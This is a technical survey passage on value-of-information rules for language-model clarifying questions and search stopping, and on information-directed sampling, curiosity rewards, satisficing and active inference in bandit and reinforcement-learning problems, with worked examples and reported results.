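Since the beginning of 2026, several groups have used one-step rules to decide when a language model should ask its user a question. For example, a request to book a flight to London may leave out the budget and departure time, so the assistant can either guess or ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model list the user's possible intentions and assign them probabilities. For each candidate question, the model predicts the possible answers and updates the probabilities for each. The program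 then computes how much better the best action would be, on average, after hearing the answer, and subtracts a penalty for the user's trouble. If no question has a positive net value, the assistant acts.

The rule takes the stakes into account, unlike a rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence. Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games that had the same penalty per question. Identifying the correct animal out of 100 was worth 1, and diagnosing the correct disease out of 15 from a real patient's conversation with a doctor was worth 10. The assistant kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

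They also varied the cost, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two games combined. For each cost, they compared the rule with the best of several simpler strategies, after trying nine settings of each simpler strategy.

| Cost setting | One-step value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

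The comparison favors the alternatives, since nobody would know their best settings in advance. But in the last row, the best strategy was to ask nothing, which scored 0, and the rule's score was negative. An assistant with accurate probabilities could not expect to score below 0 by following the rule, because it would ask a question only when it correctly expected the answer to add more to its score than asking took away. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

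Increasing returns are a problem in this kind of game too. If all 100 animals are equally likely, any yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so it is worth 0.01. Seven questions that each halve the list would identify the animal for certain. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, they would raise the expected reward by 0.99 for a total penalty of 0.35, but a one-step assistant would ask nothing because the first question is worth less than its penalty.

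In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add the possibility that the user will correct a mistake. Their method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and perhaps receiving a correction. If corrections take little effort, a wrong first attempt can be as informative as a question. In tests on ambiguous factual questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer clarifying questions and corrections in total when users could correct it.

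They also built a version that maximized information gain instead of value. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, this version came close to REVOIR in accuracy, as did one that asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a threshold. But both asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. The extra questions reduced uncertainty about the user's intention but did not improve the answer much. With ordinary prompting, the models asked too few questions, and above a low level of reasoning effort they asked even fewer, apparently because they used the extra reasoning on the answer.

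In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. Better timing alone can't explain this last margin, because more answers shouldn't hurt an assistant that uses them well. REVOIR also had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. Without them, it only about matched the assistant that always asked, though it asked one-eleventh as many questions. All the users in these tests were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their one-step estimate myopic and want to extend it to several steps.

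Dong and colleagues warn that resolving an ambiguity can mean asking for medical symptoms or other sensitive details. The rule accounts for the loss of privacy only if the designers include it in c, along with the user's time.

### Language models that search

Similar rules can determine when a model should stop looking things up. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) describes a controller that retrieves a document only if the estimated benefit exceeds the cost. In what the paper calls an illustrative test, on 60 questions with GPT-4.1, the controller made 63% as many retrievals as a system that always retrieved once. The controller estimated the model's uncertainty from how much its answers varied across repeated attempts at the same question, which is only a rough stand-in for the value of a document.

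*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule during training that is slower to end the search. The model is instructed to stop only after several searches in a row have been of little use, and can be instructed to continue if recent searches were useful and its answer is still weak. Waiting for several poor results gives the model a chance to find facts that are useful only in combination, but the rule is based on how useful past searches were and doesn't estimate the value of the next one.

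Language models don't reliably follow such a rule on their own. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that rated the usefulness of each search result and could search again or stop. The agents stopped indiscriminately when given permission to stop, and when given a budget they stopped when it ran out. Writing the stopping rule or the price of a search into the prompt helped only partly.

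In one experiment, the search tool was failing and the agents could switch to a backup that worked. As useless results accumulated, the probability that an unaided agent would leave the failing tool rose by at most 0.02. When the experimenters disabled the tool after five results that the agent had judged useless, the probability rose by 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.30 for Qwen3-8B. Some of that rise is automatic, since an agent can't keep using a disabled tool. But the agents had already recognized that the results were useless, and it took a program outside the model to act on that judgment.

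## Information-directed sampling: regret paid per bit

The knowledge gradient never tries action 2 in the known standard game, because a single win would not change the agent's next choice. Each result would still provide some information about which action is best, and *information-directed sampling* (IDS) takes that information into account. Like the knowledge gradient, IDS looks only one observation ahead, but it measures the observation in bits of information about the best action and weighs those bits against the regret incurred to obtain them.

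### One round of the rule

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, define the rule with two numbers for each action a. Δ(a) is the expected regret from playing a once. g(a) is the information gain, in bits, about which action is best. The agent can randomize, so it chooses a probability for each action, written together as π, and averages both numbers over those probabilities. It picks the π with the lowest *information ratio*:

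Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

The first round of the known standard game goes like this:

1. The agent's probability that action 2 is good is 0.2.
2. Action 1 loses 1/4 if action 2 is good, so its expected regret is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Action 2 loses 1/4 if it is bad, so its expected regret is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.
3. Playing action 1 yields 0 bits about which action is best, and playing action 2 yields 0.123 bits.
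4. If the agent plays action 2 with probability q, its expected regret is 0.05 + 0.15q and its information gain is 0.123q. The ratio (0.05 + 0.15q)²/(0.123q) is lowest at q = 1/3, where it is 0.24.
5. The agent draws an action with these probabilities, sees the reward and updates its beliefs.

Thompson sampling would play action 2 with probability 0.2, for a ratio of 0.26, and always playing action 2 would give 0.33. Always playing action 1 gives some regret and no information, so its ratio is infinite. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), which applies the rule to problems with several objectives, states this convention. Under it, IDS never plays an uninformative action with probability 1 while that action might be the wrong one.

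### Why the agent randomizes

Russo and Van Roy use the same game to show that some randomness is necessary. Suppose a rule always makes the same choice given the same beliefs. If the agent ever chooses action 1, its beliefs stop changing, so it repeats that choice forever, even if action 2 is good. If the agent never chooses action 1, it plays action 2 forever, even if action 2 is bad. For any such rule, there is a prior from which expected regret grows in proportion to time. A Bayes-optimal agent that knows when the game ends doesn't need to randomize, because its choice also depends on the number of rounds left.

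The agent never needs to randomize over more than two actions. Each action can be plotted as a point, with expected regret on one axis and information gain on the other. When the ratio is at its minimum, all the actions the agent uses lie on one straight line, since otherwise it could lower the ratio by shifting probability between them. Some mixture of the two actions at the ends of that line has the same regret and information gain, and so the same ratio. A program can therefore find the best mixture by checking every pair of actions. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) does this for an agent that observes some context before each choice, using the regret and information gain for that context.

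### Actions that can't be best

Thompson sampling and UCB rules play only actions that could turn out to be the best, no matter how much the agent could learn from the others.

In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of K arms pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and each arm is equally likely to be the winner. There is also an action 0, which pays 1/(2k) if arm k is the winner. This payment identifies the winner, but it is never more than 1/2, so action 0 is never the best action. With K = 100, the agent has these options at the start:

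| Choice | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try one arm | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 12 |
| Play action 0 | 0.97 | 6.6 bits | 0.14 |

IDS plays action 0 once and the winning arm from then on, so its total regret is below 1 for any K. Thompson sampling and UCB rule out one arm at a time, and their regret averages about 50. Action 0 also has the highest expected reward at the start, so even a greedy agent would choose it. But IDS would still choose action 0 if it gave no reward and only revealed the winning arm.

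Another example is a *sparse linear* problem, in which only one of d features matters. The agent can test any group of features. If the group contains the right feature, the reward is 1 divided by the size of the group, and otherwise it is 0. All groups drawn from the remaining candidates have the same expected reward, so they differ only in how much the agent learns from testing them. With d = 128, testing one feature yields 0.07 bits and testing half yields 1 bit. IDS therefore halves the candidates with each test and finds the feature in log₂ 128 = 7 tests, with a regret of about 6. Thompson sampling and UCB test only single features, because only a single feature can give a reward of 1. They may need about 128 tests, and their average regret is about 64.

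The knowledge gradient does no better if the agent also has a safe action with a reward of 1/2. Only testing a single feature could immediately reveal an action with a higher reward, so the knowledge gradient assigns no value to testing half the list. With enough rounds left, it tests the features one by one, while IDS still halves the list.

### From the ratio to a regret bound

A limit on the information ratio also limits total regret. Suppose the ratio is at most λ in every round, and let H be the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about the best action.

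1. In each round, the squared expected regret is at most λ times the information gain, so the regret is at most √(λg).
2. The information gains add up to at most H on average, because entropy starts at H and can't fall below zero.
3. For a fixed total of information, the sum of the square roots is largest when the information is spread evenly over the T rounds. Each round then yields H/T bits, and the total regret is at most T × √(λH/T) = √(λHT).

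In the known standard game, the ratio under IDS never exceeds 0.32 and H is 0.72 bits, so expected regret is at most about 0.48√T. After 1,000 rounds this bound is about 15, compared with a regret of 50 for an agent that always plays action 1.

Russo and Van Roy show that when rewards are between 0 and 1, λ is at most about 0.35 times the number of actions. It is smaller if one action provides information about others. When reward depends linearly on d features, λ is at most 0.35d, however many actions there are. For 1,000 actions described by five features, using the linear bound on λ lowers the bound on regret over 10,000 rounds from about 5,900 to 416.

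*Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) studies problems with many features, only s of which matter. It bounds a version of the information ratio that cubes regret instead of squaring it, and the bound depends on s but not on the total number of features. The same argument then gives regret that grows like T^(2/3) over T rounds. This is faster growth than √T, but the guarantee can still be better when there are more features than rounds.

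Russo and Van Roy get their main bounds from an earlier analysis of Thompson sampling. IDS could choose the same action distribution as Thompson sampling, so its ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's. The general bounds are therefore the same for both methods, and the evidence that IDS does better comes from particular examples and simulations.

### Simulated regret

Russo and Van Roy compared the rules on three standard kinds of bandit where Thompson sampling and UCB already do well. The first two each had ten independent actions and ran for 1,000 rounds. The third had 30 actions described by five features. Variance-based IDS replaces bits with how much an action's expected reward varies depending on which action is best, which is easier to compute. Bayes UCB is a confidence-bound rule that uses the posterior. The table gives average total regret.

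| Rule | Win-or-lose rewards | Gaussian rewards | Linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | not run | not run |
| Variance-based IDS | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG(*) | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

KG(*) came close to or beat IDS, but it used the number of rounds as an input. A UCB rule tuned on the Gaussian problem also beat variance-based IDS on that problem, with a regret of 53.8.

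With Gaussian rewards, the median regret was 39 for variance-based IDS and 62 for Thompson sampling, but in the worst 5% of runs, regret exceeded 158 for IDS and 127 for Thompson sampling. IDS's very bad runs presumably happened because it sometimes stayed with a poor action for a long time. IDS was also slower, taking 11 milliseconds per decision with ten win-or-lose actions, about 400 times as long as Thompson sampling.

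Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, on problems with independent actions, any rule that does well across the whole class must have regret that eventually grows at least as fast as a known multiple of log T. Thompson sampling and Bayes UCB provably match this limit for win-or-lose rewards. Russo and Van Roy's simulation of 10,000 rounds suggests that IDS does too, but they did not prove it. Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues later designed a version of IDS for linear bandits that provably matches the corresponding limit (*Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, 2021).

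### A limited supply of bits at a rising price

The agent's initial uncertainty of 0.72 bits limits the information it can buy in the known standard game, but not the price it will pay, as a run of losses on action 2 shows:

| Losses so far | Probability that action 2 is good | Chance that IDS plays it | Reward given up per bit when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1 in 3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 1 in 11 | 3.8 |
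| 2 | 0.027 | 1 in 35 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 1 in 107 | 34 |

The regret per bit roughly triples with each loss, and the agent keeps exploring, but less often. If p is the probability that action 2 is good, the agent gives up an average of 0.25p in reward per round while p is below 1/3. This is exactly the value of perfect information for a single round.

The average sacrifice per round therefore falls below any fixed level as the agent learns that action 2 is bad. But the drive is not strictly satiable, because the agent always has some chance of giving up nearly 0.25 for one more observation. If action 2 is bad, the number of times the agent plays it grows without limit, though only like log T. Going from a million rounds to a billion adds about a dozen plays, with a total loss of about 3.

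This makes sense in a game that never ends, where even a small chance of a permanent improvement justifies another try. It is a mistake in a short game, but IDS can't avoid it because the ratio doesn't depend on how many rounds are left. In the last round, an IDS agent with the original prior would still play action 2 a third of the time, although it could never use what it learned. Over ten rounds, its expected total reward is 4.85, compared with 5 for an agent that never explores and 5.004 for the Bayes-optimal agent. In the sparse problem with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2, an IDS agent with only three rounds would halve the list in every round. Its expected total reward would be about 0.05, compared with 1.5 from always playing the safe action.

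Minimizing the ratio can also lead the agent to accept regret for almost no information. When only one of two actions is informative, the size of its information gain rescales the ratio but doesn't change which mix of the two minimizes it. If the agent could see the result of action 2 only one time in a thousand, the information gain would fall a thousandfold, but the agent would still start by playing action 2 a third of the time.

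The loss from ignoring the horizon can be small. In the simulations with Gaussian rewards, the knowledge gradient, which was given the length of the game, had a regret of 9.2 over ten rounds, compared with 9.8 for variance-based IDS. Over 2,000 rounds, its regret was 80.0, compared with 68.4 for variance-based IDS. Russo and Van Roy think that IDS could be adapted to explore less as the end approaches, but leave this to future work.

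### When a discounted version stops

Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, adapt the rule to discounted rewards by replacing the information gain g with

(1 − γ) · H + γ · g

where H is now the entropy of the agent's current beliefs. The first term is the same for every action, so action 1 no longer has an infinite ratio and the agent can stop exploring for good. As γ approaches 1, the rule becomes ordinary IDS. As γ approaches 0, the agent simply minimizes its immediate regret.

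Hirling and colleagues also vary the power of regret in the ratio. The standard choice is to square it, and another is to leave it unsquared. One class of problems they study has one fair coin and one coin of unknown bias, which includes the known standard game. Applying their formulas to that game shows how far losses must lead wins before the agent abandons action 2:

| Discount factor γ | Bayes-optimal | Squared regret | Unsquared regret |
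|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | never tries it | never tries it |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9999 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Discounted IDS mostly stops too early here, and Hirling and colleagues find the same in general for problems with one fair coin. The undiscounted rule never stops, so neither version reliably stops when more information is no longer worth the regret of getting it.

With two uncertain coins, leaving regret unsquared usually worked better than squaring it, but it sometimes led to too much exploration. The best power depended on the coins and on γ, so it has to be tuned, much like the weight of a curiosity reward. The original rule avoids this tuning. No tuning is needed when both coins are equally informative, because every version of IDS then picks the coin with the higher expected reward, which is optimal.

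### Information that takes several steps to reach

In a maze, the first steps towards an informative place may reveal nothing. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a chain of τ states. At each state the agent can leave for a known reward or continue. The reward at the far end is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent learns which only by going all the way. Each earlier step has zero information gain, so ordinary IDS gives the agent no reason to set out.

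Lu and colleagues' method, *value-IDS*, calculates the information gain as if the agent were about to observe the Q-value (the long-run return) of its action. The Q-value of continuing depends on the unknown reward at the end of the chain, so continuing counts as informative from the first step. The agent has only one bit to learn, and they prove that its regret over T steps is at most ½√(τT/2). For a chain of τ = 20 states and T = 10,000 steps, this bound is 158. If an agent explores only by occasionally acting at random, its regret grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

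The proof covers only this simple class of environments. Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, proved more general bounds for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, using a version of IDS that seeks information about the whole environment. They also showed that the same bound holds for an easier-to-compute version, which adds a weighted information gain to the expected return instead of minimizing a ratio. The added term is much like a curiosity reward.

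Lu and colleagues found that agents using approximations can overlook useful information. They tested a bandit with an action that reveals useful information but always gives zero reward. An agent that measured only the variance of rewards ignored this action because its reward never varied. The agent began to use the action when they had it measure the variance of the revealing signal too.

Even with that signal included, IDS can leave the chain just before it reaches the information. In another version of the chain, exactly one exit gives a reward of 1, and the last state gives no reward but reveals which exit that is. At the state just before the end, leaving can't earn less in the current episode than continuing. Leaving therefore has zero expected regret and a ratio of zero, however much the last state would reveal. The agent walks almost to the end, leaves, and does the same in the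 next episode, although the information would have helped in every later one. The number of episodes it needed to find the rewarded exit grew in proportion to the length of the chain.

Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding a small constant to the squared regret, so that no action has a ratio of zero. The number of episodes then stayed about the same for every chain length they tested. Constants of very different sizes worked, but they have no principled way to choose the constant in general. A Bayes-optimal agent wouldn't need the constant, because its plan already includes the reward from later episodes.

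## Information about the best action or about the whole environment

An exploration rule that gives up reward to gain bits of information has to specify what those bits are about. Information-directed sampling, in its main version, counts only bits about which action is best. A designer could instead reward the agent for learning about everything it doesn't know. What an agent tries to learn about is its *learning target*, and the choice of target can matter more than how much reward the agent gives up per bit.

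### A shop with nothing to learn

Russo and Van Roy describe an online shop that decides which of n products to show a customer. The customer values the products at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. The shop knows these values but not which product has which. In each round, the customer picks the best product on display and leaves a review that reveals its value, which is also the shop's reward.

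The shop doesn't need to learn anything, because if it shows every product, the customer finds the favorite and the reward is 1, whatever the customer's tastes are. The best action is certain from the start, so the shop can gain no bits of information about it.

Now suppose the agent running the shop maximizes its expected reward plus β times its information gain about all of the customer's preferences. With 1,000 products and β = 0.2 per bit, it behaves like this:

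1. In round 1 it shows everything, gets a reward of 1 and learns which product is the favorite, which is about 10 bits.
2. Showing everything again would give a reward of 1 and no information. Hiding the favorite gives only 1/2 but reveals the second choice, which is another 10 bits. The total is 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5, so the agent hides the favorite.
3. In round k it hides the k − 1 products it has already ranked, for a reward of 1/k and log₂(1,001 − k) bits.
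4. It goes back to showing everything once 0.2 × log₂(1,001 − k) is less than 1 − 1/k, which first happens in round 970.

By then the agent has given up about 962 in reward for information it can't use. It would learn slightly more per round from some other partial displays, but the problem is the same. The agent avoids the full display as long as any partial one has a total above 1.

### Which drives for information have a limit

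Open-ended curiosity can have a built-in limit, as task-driven curiosity does. The agent in the shop had to stop exploring eventually, and did, because it had a finite amount to learn. Its uncertainty about the order of 1,000 products was log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. It never gave up more than 0.2 in reward per expected bit, so the total reward it could expect to give up was at most about 1,706.

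The same argument works for any list of hypotheses with finite entropy. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) uses it in one of its proofs. If each observation carries a penalty c and the starting entropy is H, an agent with curiosity weight β expects to make at most βH/c observations.

This limit can be tighter than the task-driven agent's. In the known standard game, H is 0.72 bits. With β = 1 and a fee of 0.1, an agent rewarded only for information about action 2 expects to buy at most 7 demonstrations, compared with a limit of 50 for a task-driven agent with 100 later rounds. The task-driven agent's limit depends on how much reward is at stake, while the curious agent's depends on β and how much there is to know.

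The second kind of limit disappears when the unknown is a continuous quantity. Suppose action 2 has an unknown average reward μ, and the agent's prior for μ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each observation adds normally distributed noise, also with standard deviation 1. The information gain from n observations is ½ log₂(1 + n) bits, which grows without limit as n increases. With d such independent unknowns, each observed n times, the total gain is d times as large.

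Suppose the only alternative to action 2 always gives a reward of 0. Perfect information about μ is then worth 0.399 per later round, because the agent could take action 2 exactly when μ is positive. The table compares the two measures.

| Observations | Bits about μ | Value per later round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.380 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.397 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 0.399 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.399 |

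After 100 observations, the agent has nearly all the value it will ever get, but it has yet to gain two-thirds of the bits in the table. A curious agent that buys observations singly would still stop, because the nth one yields only about 0.72/n bits. With β = 1 and a fee of 0.01 per observation, it buys about 70. If it could buy in bulk, it would accept any fee, provided the bundle was large enough. The task-driven agent with 100 observations would give up at most 0.002 per later round for a bundle of any size.

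Changing the learning target also restores the limit on how much the agent has to learn. An agent that wants to know only which of the two actions is better has at most 1 bit to learn, however finely μ can vary. The entropy of a rich environment can be enormous or infinite, so an agent that tries to identify the whole environment may never finish. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) call this problem the "curse of curiosity" in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*.

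### The alarm and the display

Some designers want an agent to learn about the whole environment, for example because they don't yet know what they will use the agent for. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) ask which curiosity rewards lead an agent to do this if it maximizes them perfectly.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play mode doesn't reveal this but keeps the display on. The display responds to button presses with digits and random colors, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

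Viteri and colleagues compare the modes by extending the idea of garbling from Blackwell's theorem. One policy explores at least as well as another if a program could use the first policy's records to produce accurate imitations of the second's in every possible world. The program may use randomness, but it isn't told which world is real. An inspecting agent's records are enough to imitate those of an agent in play mode, because the program can generate the display's output from the known rule. The reverse is impossible because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent, so any guess at the inspection result has at least a 1/2 chance of being wrong in some possible world.

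Inspection is therefore strictly better exploration, but several curiosity rewards favor play:

- A count bonus favors play over any run of 64 steps or more, because the active display keeps producing a wider mix of observations.
- Two rewards for unpredictable observations favor play at every discount factor, because the colors are random.
- *Empowerment*, a reward for influence over future observations, favors play because the display responds to the buttons.

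Rewards for visiting varied states or taking varied actions failed in similar small environments. An agent rewarded for both varied actions and varied next states consulted the one informative source only a third of the time.

An agent that maximizes information gain prefers inspection at every discount factor below 1 and is indifferent without discounting. The prior gives the alarm a 1/2 chance of never ringing and halves the probability with each further step of delay, so the agent has 2 bits to learn, even though infinitely many delays are possible. It eventually learns both bits by listening, whichever mode it chose. An agent that valued information only for a task would be indifferent at any discount factor, unless some decision depended on the alarm.

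Rewards for changes in belief can also fail if they pay for the path the beliefs take. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, there are four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action reveals all four at once. The other reveals three of them in successive steps and never reveals the fourth. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in steps |
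|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared change in their square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |

The last two rewards are higher when the agent learns less, and this holds for any discount factor of 0.9 or more. The first two avoid this problem because their expected total depends only on the agent's initial and final beliefs.

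Viteri and colleagues prove that this is enough when the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each one a nonzero probability. A policy that explores strictly better then has strictly higher undiscounted information gain. The same holds for the Brier reward and for any reward equal to the increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the beliefs. The result can fail with infinitely many worlds, because an agent's average uncertainty can go to zero while its records still don't help it tell some pairs of worlds apart, as in the alarm example.

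The theorem implies that an agent that maximizes one of these rewards alone will always choose the more informative policy, even if the extra information is irrelevant to anything it will ever do. This suits designers who want thorough exploration, but not those who want the agent to learn only what its task requires.

Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that directly measures how well an agent's records can imitate the records from other experiments. For any set of worlds, the score increases with every strict improvement in exploration. No algorithm can compute such a score for every computable policy, so they tested two simplified versions on 22 small sets of four or eight worlds. One minimized the average imitation error over 128 three-step experiments, and the other minimized the largest error. They then checked each resulting three-step policy against all 32,768 four-step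 experiments and recorded its worst error.

The version that minimized average error beat the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two. But this is little evidence about whether minimizing average error is the right objective. Viteri and colleagues took that version's policies as a baseline and searched for policies with at least as much Brier reward and the lowest possible maximum error. The baseline won only 6 of these comparisons and lost 15. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither policy's records could be used to exactly imitate the other's, so the policies had learned different things and neither had explored strictly better.

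A further test checked whether new, longer policies could imitate all six methods' three-step experiments to within an error of 0.02. The table shows how many of the 22 sets each method succeeded in.

| Objective | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest average imitation error | 4 | 14 |
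| Smallest largest imitation error | 4 | 16 |

The new objectives did worse than the Brier reward with four steps and better with five. In an earlier benchmark on ten sets of worlds, they had no wins, five ties and five losses against the Brier reward, and failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers designed the later comparisons after looking at the cases. These experiments don't establish a better objective for practical use, and the theorems seem more informative.

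### Settling for a good-enough action

Even identifying just the best action can require too much information. If the action is to set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, finding the exact best setting takes infinitely many bits. Getting within 0.01 of it takes only about log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, if every position is equally likely to be best. Aiming for an action that is good enough, rather than the best one, is called *satisficing*.

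Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent choose how good is good enough. They use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory behind lossy compression, which calculates how few bits can describe something to within a given error. Their agent looks for a target action that minimizes

I(environment; target action) + w · E[(best reward − target's reward)²]

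The first term is the number of bits of information about the environment that the agent needs to identify the target. The second is the target's squared shortfall, weighted by w, which the designer chooses.

In the known standard game, identifying the best action takes 0.72 bits. A target that is the wrong action one time in ten takes only 0.25 bits and loses an average of 0.025 per round, while always targeting action 1 takes no bits and loses 0.05. If w is below 32, the formula selects action 1 and the agent has nothing to learn. As w rises further, the target approaches the best action.

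In every round, Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm recalculates the target from the current posterior, then applies Thompson sampling to that target instead of the best action. They prove that the total information the agent expects to gain about its successive targets is at most the formula's value for any target it could have chosen at the start. An easy target that is nearly as good as the best action therefore limits how much the agent expects to learn, even when the best action has infinite entropy.

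Their bound on regret shows what the agent gives up in return. Over T rounds, regret is at most

2√(ΓT · I(environment; target action)) + 2Tε

where Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio and ε is the typical size of the target's shortfall. The first term grows with √T and the second with T, so a fixed shortfall eventually matters more than the cost of learning. For this reason, the theorem sets w to T/Γ, which means that an agent with twice as many rounds should put twice as much weight on the shortfall. It then has more to learn.

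In simulated bandits with up to 250 actions, an agent with a very low w acted almost at random, and one with a very high w behaved like Thompson sampling. Some values in between found the best action faster than Thompson sampling. This is possible because a target that allows a shortfall smaller than the gap between the best and second-best actions still leads to the best action, but takes fewer bits to learn. The right value of w isn't known in advance, so Arumugam and Van Roy also tried setting it in each round to the inverse of an estimated information ratio. This helped markedly with win-or-lose rewards but only slightly with Gaussian ones. In a later paper, they combined these targets with information-directed sampling and reported a similar improvement over ordinary information-directed sampling.

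*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes the same approach for Markov decision processes, with a simplified model of the world as the learning target. A robot would need to learn the laws of motion almost perfectly to identify its environment exactly, but it can usually choose good actions with a cruder model. The regret bound again has one term that grows with the number of bits in the simplified model and another that grows with the error from simplifying.

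### Curiosity in active inference

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience, developed by Karl Friston and others, in which an agent chooses actions by minimizing its *expected free energy*. This quantity combines information gain with progress towards a goal:

G = −(information gain about s) − E[log p(outcome)]

Here s is whatever unknown the designer wants the agent to learn about. The distribution p expresses the goal as a prediction, giving high probability to outcomes the designer wants. Minimizing G therefore favors actions that are informative, lead to wanted outcomes, or both.

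The formula has no explicit curiosity weight, but the choice of the distribution p implicitly sets one. Suppose p assigns a probability of 0.75 to a win in the known standard game and 0.25 to a loss. A win is then worth log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, more than a loss. Playing action 2 lowers the chance of a win by 0.15, which is equivalent to losing 0.24 bits, and gains only 0.12 bits of information, so the agent plays action 1. If p instead assigns a probability of 0.6 to a win, the same drop is equivalent to losing only 0.09 bits, which is less than the information gain, so the agent plays action 2.

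Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, make the weight explicit. They derive p from a cost h for each outcome, and the agent then maximizes

β · (information gain about s) − E[h(outcome)]

This formula adds a curiosity reward to the task reward. It doesn't calculate how much the information would improve later decisions, so whether the agent's curiosity ends depends on s and β.

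With a fixed β, it does end in the known standard game. The agent plays action 2 as long as the reward it gives up per bit is below β. As with information-directed sampling, that price starts at 1.2 and roughly triples each time losses extend their lead, so after enough losses the agent stops for good. With a suitable weight, it gives up at the same point as a Bayes-optimal agent:

| Curiosity weight β | Gives up when losses lead by | Bayes-optimal discount factor γ with the same rule |
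|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.999 |

But the designer has to find these weights, which differ by a factor of 100. A Bayes-optimal agent derives its stopping point from the discount factor.

Even with a fixed β, an agent in a richer environment may never stop being curious. If s covers all of Sun and colleagues' endless row of slot machines, where each new machine is more informative than the last, the agent would give up more and more reward to try the next one.

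### How large the curiosity weight should be

*Curiosity is Knowledge* proves that an active-inference agent comes to believe the truth if β, the weight it puts on information gain, is large enough and some further conditions hold. At every step, β must be at least the lowest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available actions. This ensures that the information reward of at least one action equals or exceeds its expected cost.

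This condition is demanding. Suppose the cost in the known standard game is 1 for a loss and 0 for a win. The lowest ratio is then 5.3 at the start, and it rises to 13, 36 and 104 after one, two and three losses on action 2. Even the best action often loses, so the expected cost stays high while the available information runs out. To satisfy the condition, the designers would have to keep raising the weight as the agent has less left to learn. This would also weaken the bound on how long learning takes, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest weight used.

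The theorem also requires that the wrong hypotheses predict, on average, a higher cost for the action taken than the true hypothesis does. If action 2 is bad, the wrong hypothesis predicts a lower cost for it, so the theorem doesn't apply. It can apply when action 2 is good.

A second theorem bounds regret under the same requirement on β, for smooth objectives and Gaussian noise. The bound includes the largest weight multiplied by the most information the agent could gain, so a weight above the minimum only weakens the guarantee. Simulation results were consistent with this. In a one-dimensional search with weights from 0.3 to 6, the smallest weight gave the lowest regret. When the agent had to locate the source of a chemical plume or estimate the wind, it needed a larger weight in tasks with less informative sensors, but too large a weight made its estimates worse.

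The paper recommends starting with a large weight and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. It also suggests raising the weight when the expected information gain is small. These suggestions conflict late in learning, when the agent is confident and its expected gains are therefore small.

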